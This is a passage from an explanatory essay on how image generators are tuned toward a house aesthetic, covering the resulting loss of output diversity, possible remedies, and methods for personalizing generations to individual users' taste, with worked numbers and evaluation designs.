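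Krea then fine-tuned the model on hand-picked images that matched its taste. Adding good images from its earlier generator, Krea 1, made the checkpoints more stable. Training on generated images is a notable choice for a model meant to avoid the AI look, and Krea was stricter about such images when it pretrained Krea 2.

After fine-tuning, Krea applied preference optimization with TPO, often in several rounds. The annotators knew the model's weaknesses and worked towards one clear artistic direction. Krea says that good post-training needs surprisingly little data, under a million examples, and that quality matters most. That upper limit is 500 times the size of Emu's tuning set.

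Krea argues for one shared taste only in aesthetics. For spelling, anatomy and following the prompt, it wants large and varied data, because these have a right answer and more raters help to find it. For aesthetics, it considers mixing different preferences almost adversarial. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, Krea found that such mixing leads to simple, symmetrical compositions and softened textures.

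Little published evidence supports this argument. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* claims that the model overcomes the AI look and matches the closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference, but gives no figures. Krea also changed the starting model, the tuning images and the annotators at the same time. To show that a single taste works better, Krea would have to train the same raw model twice on the same number of careful votes, once from annotators who agree and once from annotators who don't.

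It is also unclear how varied the result is. Black Forest Labs calls the images diverse, while Krea describes a deliberate narrowing. Both can be right if FLUX.1 Krea's images vary more than those of the ordinary FLUX.1 [dev] but less than those of flux-dev-raw. Comparing the average pairwise distance between each model's images would settle this. Outsiders can run a similar test on Krea 2, which Krea offers as both a "diverse, malleable" RAW checkpoint and a faster Turbo version. However, Turbo's compression to eight steps could also affect variety, so the test wouldn't isolate the effect of preference training.

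One objection is that Krea replaced one default with another. A user who wants neither glossy portraits nor natural-looking photographs gains nothing, and if enough people use the model, viewers will learn to recognise its style too. The annotators' taste also affects the images of everyone who types a short prompt, and those users have no say in it.

I find the objection only half convincing, because variety within a model is different from variety across models. Ten generators tuned to ten distinct tastes would give users more choice than ten tuned to the same average taste, even if each had a narrow range. But this works only if developers choose different styles and users are willing to switch between models. It also requires raw base models, which Krea had trouble finding.

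Krea has since moved towards a wider range of styles, and Lee and colleagues describe Krea 2 as opening up a broad visual space instead of offering a single polished default. In-house annotators still make the final judgments, so the company has kept part of its 2025 argument while giving users more ways to avoid the default.

### The case for a polished default

Many people who type "a cat reading a book" want one attractive, realistic picture of a cat. Someone who prefers a linocut can add that word to the prompt. On this view, a generator shouldn't surprise everyone to please a few. Emu's results offer some support, since raters preferred the tuned model's images to the untuned model's by a wide margin.

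Narrowing also makes images more reliable. In the forum thread *Recurring bigasp flesh monstrosities*, a commenter argues that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have to narrow a model's outputs to avoid malformed bodies, and that careful training can limit the loss of variety. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits Zhang and Liu's results, in which variety fell on every skill while accuracy rose.

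However, pairwise votes probably overstate how well a polished default serves people over time. A rater who compares two portraits doesn't see that the winner resembles the last hundred winners. Votes also leave out people who would have liked a drawing but didn't think to ask for one. If a model makes 30% of its images drawings when the prompt doesn't specify a style, a set of four will include at least one drawing 76% of the time, compared with 19% of the time if the model makes only 5% of them drawings.

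The best default therefore depends on the product. A service that makes quick pictures for presentations has good reason to favor polished images. For designers looking for ideas, four versions of the same safe image are little more useful than one.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps preserve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | the original model's mix of styles | slower gains, and old mistakes survive too |
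| Diversity reward | differences among images for one prompt | weaker or merely strange images if the reward is too strong |
| Early stopping or a weaker adapter | the variety of a less trained model | less reliability, and loss of skills that appear late |
| Style controls | the user's ability to leave the default | effort from the user, while the default stays the same |
| Separate raw and polished checkpoints | a broad model for people who want to train their own | two models to maintain, and less reliable images from the raw one |

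A KL penalty can only preserve variety that the original model has. If two styles earn equal rewards, ideal training would keep them in their original proportions, so a style that made up 2% of the output would stay rare even if people liked it as much as the common one. The penalty's strength also matters. In He and colleagues' test, a penalty on every image preserved variety but limited the gain on GenEval. Flow-GRPO's released model gained much more with a penalty, but Zhang and Liu measured the one-third loss of variety in that same model.

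A diversity reward acts directly on the differences between images. In a simple version, each image earns a bonus for its average distance from the others in its group of $G$:

$$r_i' = r_i + \frac{\eta}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The diversity bonus has to differ between images in a group, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and a bonus shared by the whole group would cancel out.

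Suppose two similar images are 0.1 apart and a third, unusual image is 0.5 from each. The three bonuses before weighting are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. If the similar images have a reward of 1.0 and the unusual one 0.9, training favours the unusual image when $\eta$ is above 0.5 and the similar pair when it is below, so a small change in the weight can reverse the direction of training.

This may explain why variety collapsed when Lee and colleagues reduced the diversity reward for Krea 2's prompt expander. They then kept the reward active throughout training. During fine-tuning, they had also given the expander extra examples of visually rich and artistic images, and a slight bias towards photography for prompts that called for it.

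Rewarding variety among images from the same prompt doesn't necessarily remove the AI look. The generator can earn the reward by changing poses and layouts while every image stays glossy, like model A in the earlier example. Rewarding any unusual image can also encourage nonsensical ones, so GARDO rewards unusual images only when they are also good.

Early stopping requires no new reward, but a developer who stops training as soon as variety starts to fall may miss skills that appear late, as spatial relations did in Zhang and Liu's training runs.

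If training used a LoRA adapter, the developer can instead reduce the adapter's strength after training. Zhang and Liu tried this with Flow-GRPO's adapter. At half strength, 96% of spatial prompts had at least one correct image in 16, almost as many as at full strength. But a single image was correct only 59% of the time, compared with 94% at full strength. Half strength could suit a tool that shows users many options, though the developer would still have to check how much variety it restores.

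Style controls make it easier for users to avoid a model's default look, but they don't change the default. Krea 2 accepts one or more reference images, and users can set how strongly each affects the result. Separating style from content is difficult, and a common failure during development was that objects from the reference image appeared in the new picture. Lee and colleagues used a self-supervised training method, followed by preference optimization, to reduce this. Reference images help people who already know what they want, but users who enter a short prompt and accept the first result will still get the default look.

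A developer could also try to penalise the look itself. Krea tested this by using a small classifier that distinguished AI images from others as a reward, but had little success. Fine-tuning directly on high-quality photographs worked more reliably.

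## Adapting image generators to individual taste

A developer can also give each user a different default, so that even a short prompt produces an image that person likes. This helps most when people disagree, because a single reward reflects only their average preference. Suppose half of the users give images A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 2 and 3. Each image averages 2 points, so a reward based on the average can't rank them, even though every user has a favorite.

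| Image | First half of users | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose half of users score styles A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1 points, and the other half score them at 1, 2 and 3. Every pairwise vote ends in a draw, so a reward model fitted to the votes gives all three styles the same score, even though B is nobody's first choice. Any shared default, including a carefully chosen house style, gives users an average of 2 points, while showing each half its favourite gives them 3.

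### How much people disagree

*ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) built a taste profile for each of 20 people. For each of 12 to 15 prompts, participants ranked eight images, one made with their own profile and seven with other participants' profiles. They ranked the image made with their own profile first 65.4% of the time, compared with about 12.5% if they had all shared one taste.

This evidence is indirect because it depends on both how well the profiles work and how much people's tastes differ. The researchers also tried to limit similarity in the participants' tastes, so a random group might differ less.

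In Pick-a-Pic, other people matched users' choices only 68% of the time, partly because they didn't know what the users had in mind. A better test would show people the same pairs of images twice, some weeks apart. If they repeated their choices 90% of the time but agreed with each other only 70% of the time, most of the disagreement would come from real differences in taste.

### Ratings: Midjourney's profiles

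Most prompts leave much of the image unspecified. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, Midjourney used to fill these gaps with the combined preferences of its community. In June 2024, Midjourney began letting users apply their own preferences instead.

Midjourney users choose between images on a rating page, then add "--p" to a prompt to apply their profile. At first they had to rate at least 200 images, which takes about five minutes according to Midjourney's *Personalization for Niji*. Midjourney lowered the minimum to 40 in late 2024 (*Profiles and Moodboards*). The company expects a profile to be fairly stable by 200 ratings and says 2,000 still improve it. At the same speed, 40 ratings would take one minute and 2,000 would take 50 minutes.

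The announcement gives no test results to support these numbers, though gwern saw little benefit after about 400 comparisons, which roughly agrees with them. Midjourney's *Using the Website* lists V7 profiles as compatible with V8.2, so users don't have to build a new profile for the newer version. Midjourney also uses ratings to tune its general models, but a profile affects only the images of people who apply it.

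### Comments: ViPer

A rating doesn't show why someone likes or dislikes an image. Someone who likes cool colours but dislikes pixel art has to give a single rating to pixel art in cool colours. Salehi and colleagues therefore ask people to write what they like and dislike about a selection from around 50 images in varied styles. Comments on eight images can be enough if they are detailed.

A vision-language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colours". The researchers trained it on 5,000 simulated users, each with about 50 attributes chosen at random, whose comments GPT-4 had written. To apply the profile, the method shifts the encoded prompt $E(c)$ towards the liked attributes $V^+$ and away from the disliked ones $V^-$:

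$$\tilde c = E(c) + s\,\big(E(V^+) - E(V^-)\big)$$

It adds a similar push during guidance. The user sets the strength $s$ with a slider, and the researchers found that images stayed faithful to the prompt at values of $s$ up to 1. The generator itself needs no further training.

Participants ranked the personalized image first 86.1% of the time when the other seven images came from SDXL without a profile. This result is less informative than the 65.4% result because a profile that only made images more striking could also beat images generated without one.

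The method depends on how well people can explain their taste, and many can't. Stable Diffusion's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, so some attributes in a long profile may be left out.

### A few preference pairs: Personalized Preference Fine-tuning

Users who can't describe what they like can usually still pick between two images. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, use four such choices to represent each user. A vision-language model compares the images in each pair and writes a short profile of the user. The user embedding $u$ is the model's internal state at the last word of this profile, according to the paper's supplement.

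New attention layers feed $u$ into the generator, Stable Cascade. The researchers train only these layers, on Pick-a-Pic, with the Diffusion-DPO loss. The one change is that the model's errors now depend on the user:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(k\,\big[(e_{\text{ref}}(x_w) - e_\theta(x_w, u)) - (e_{\text{ref}}(x_l) - e_\theta(x_l, u))\big]\Big)$$

If two users disagree about a pair of images, the model can satisfy both, because each choice comes with a different user profile $u$. Training sometimes sets $u$ to zero, so the model also works for people without a profile.

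The first test of the idea used three automatic scorers in place of users. The table compares one model that receives the scorer's identity with three models, each trained for a single scorer.

| Model | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade, untrained | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| One shared model | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| Three separate models | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

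The shared model achieved 54% to 77% of the separate models' gains. Mixing the identities produced intermediate results, so a user's taste doesn't have to match one scorer exactly.

Dang and colleagues also tested personalization for real users, generating images from one prompt each for 277 people in the training data and 192 new people. GPT-4o saw each person's four image pairs and judged which of two new images that person would prefer. In a separate check, its judgments matched people's actual choices 83% of the time. The personalized model beat the original Stable Cascade in 83% of comparisons for people in the training data and 78% for new people, or 81% overall. The preprint gives an average of 76%.

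These win rates probably overstate the benefit of personalization, because the baseline model had no preference training. Standard Diffusion-DPO, which is not personalized, won about 70% of comparisons against untuned SDXL in its own study. Generating images with another user's embedding would show how much of the 81% win rate depends on the individual.

### New profiles in 2026

*PIPE* does without the vision-language model. It assumes that there are $K$ basic types of user and treats each person's reward as a mixture of theirs:

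$$r_u(x, c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_{u,k}\,r_k(x, c)$$

Logistic regression on the user's choices gives the weights $\lambda_{u,k}$, which condition a generator trained with Diffusion-DPO. Adding a new user therefore requires only $K$ weights. *PIPE* reports win rates of 66.2% against SDXL and 63.2% against the method of Dang and colleagues.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those two figures imply that the older method would win only about 53% of comparisons against SDXL. Its developers found 81%, although they used a different base generator. Such a large gap is a good reason to wait for tests in which the users themselves judge the images.

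*Premier* learns an embedding directly for each user and combines it with the prompt. The paper argues that prompts and codes inferred by language models rarely reflect a person's preferences faithfully. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses other users' data to learn one person's taste. It trains a language model to write editing instructions that suit the user.

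### Reference images: Krea 2 and moodboards

A user who already has a picture in the style they want can give it to the model, as with Krea 2's style references. Lee and colleagues designed these to follow complex styles and blend several references smoothly.

An image generator asked to copy the style of a reference image can also copy objects from it, because it is often unclear what counts as style. If the reference is a blue painting of a lighthouse at night, the blue could be part of the painting style, a result of the night setting, or the color of the lighthouse. If a user asks for a cat in that style, the generator might add a lighthouse behind the cat.

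Training data for style transfer is also scarce. Developers can take before-and-after pairs from video to train ordinary image editing, but style transfer needs images of different subjects in the same style. Krea's self-supervised training does not need labelled pairs, but Lee and colleagues do not publish its details or a leakage rate.

Several reference images with different subjects should make the style easier to identify, because the style is what they share. Midjourney's *Moodboards* describes profiles built this way from a user's chosen images. A strength setting from 0 to 1,000, with a default of 100, controls how strongly the style affects the result.

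### Train, condition or rank

A developer can use a person's preferences in three ways.

| Approach | Data from each user | Compute | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train an adapter for each user | many choices or images | a training run per user | the adapter may memorise private images |
| Condition one model on a profile | a few pairs, ratings or comments | one large training run, then little extra | the service stores a profile, and training needs many users' choices |
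| Rank ordinary samples | enough to fit a personal scorer | several images per request | the scorer could stay on the user's device |

Training separately for each user can adapt a generator most closely to one person's taste, but it is hard to offer to millions. If each adapter takes up 50 megabytes, adapters for a million users take up 50 terabytes. Image quality may also suffer. When Salehi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for a single user's attributes, the images partly matched that user's taste but looked poor.

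Ranking samples is the easiest method to try because it doesn't change the generator, but it becomes less useful if preference training has already made the samples look alike.

Conditioning is the best option for a large service that can collect enough user choices to train the shared model. Outside researchers often can't collect that many. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) cites privacy as the reason real user data is inaccessible, and uses synthetic images instead.

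A compact profile can still identify someone. Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 300 users from their embeddings, and the right person was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. Deleting the source material also may not remove the profile. If a Midjourney user deletes a moodboard, the codes already made from it keep working.

### How profiles fail

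A profile can reflect the subjects a user chose instead of the style they prefer. One of the profiles published by Dang and colleagues mentions wood grain, large windows and "unique front grille patterns", apparently because that user had been choosing between pictures of cars. The profile was then used to personalize the prompt "A needle-felted palm tree". The classifier's success may also come partly from matching subjects, since each example includes its prompt and people tend to return to favourite subjects.

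Midjourney says its personalization changes all elements of an image, so some influence on the subject is intentional. A developer who wants a model to learn only a user's style preferences can show the user pairs of images with the same subject, and vary the subject from pair to pair. The developer can then test the model with prompts such as "a teapot" to see whether unrequested subjects, such as cars or cats, still appear.

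A profile based on too few ratings is unreliable. If someone chooses muted colours 70% of the time when a pair differs in colour, there is a 35% chance that muted colours won't win a majority across four such pairs. Across 40, the chance is below 1%. But most pairs differ in other ways. If only one pair in five differs in colour, 40 ratings include just eight colour comparisons, and the chance of missing the preference is 19%. With 200 ratings, there are 40 colour comparisons and the chance is below 1% again.

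Taste also changes with the task. An illustrator may want gloomy ink drawings for a crime novel and bright, rounded shapes for a children's book. A single profile would average the two, just as a single reward averages different people's tastes. Midjourney lets users keep several named profiles, and niji・journey's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025) shows two profiles applied together as well as separately. Dang and colleagues choose a user's four examples regardless of the prompt, and suggest selecting them more actively in future. Choosing examples from similar requests would be a sensible start.

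Finally, personalization may narrow the range of images a user sees. If the service updates a profile using choices among images it has already personalized, it can amplify small preferences. Suppose half of the images are photographs, the user slightly prefers them, and each update multiplies the odds of showing one by 1.5. After five updates, 88% of the images are photographs, and the user has few chances to discover a liking for woodcuts.

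These studies tested profiles only once, so they can't show how quickly this happens in practice. A service can limit it by collecting ratings on unpersonalized images and generating one image in each set of four without the profile. It can also track the effective number of styles each user sees.

### Testing personalization for one person

An average win rate can hide the fact that profiles do nothing for some users. To test whether a profile works for one person, a developer can generate three images for each new prompt from the same starting noise: one with the person's profile, one with a randomly chosen stranger's, and one with no profile. The person then chooses between pairs of these images, blind and in random order.

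Comparing images made with a user's profile to those made with a stranger's shows whether the profile contains something individual, while comparing them to images made with no profile shows whether it is worth using. A profile can pass the first test and fail the second, for example if it captures a love of dark scenes but makes everything too dark to see. If the developer already has a model tuned on everyone's choices, that model should be the baseline in the second test. *PRISM-X* (2026) includes this kind of control for language models, comparing training on individual preferences with training on pooled ones.

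With 40 comparisons and no ties, a useless profile would win 27 or more about 2% of the time. A profile the person truly prefers 75% of the time has about a 90% chance of reaching 27, but one they prefer 60% of the time has only about a 20% chance. Forty comparisons are therefore usually enough to detect a strong benefit but not a small one.

The prompts should cover subjects and tasks absent from the person's ratings, and the test should include a separate question about which image follows the prompt better. Repeating some pairs shows how consistent the person is, which limits how well any profile can predict their choices. Repeating the whole test a few months later with new prompts shows whether the original profile still fits.
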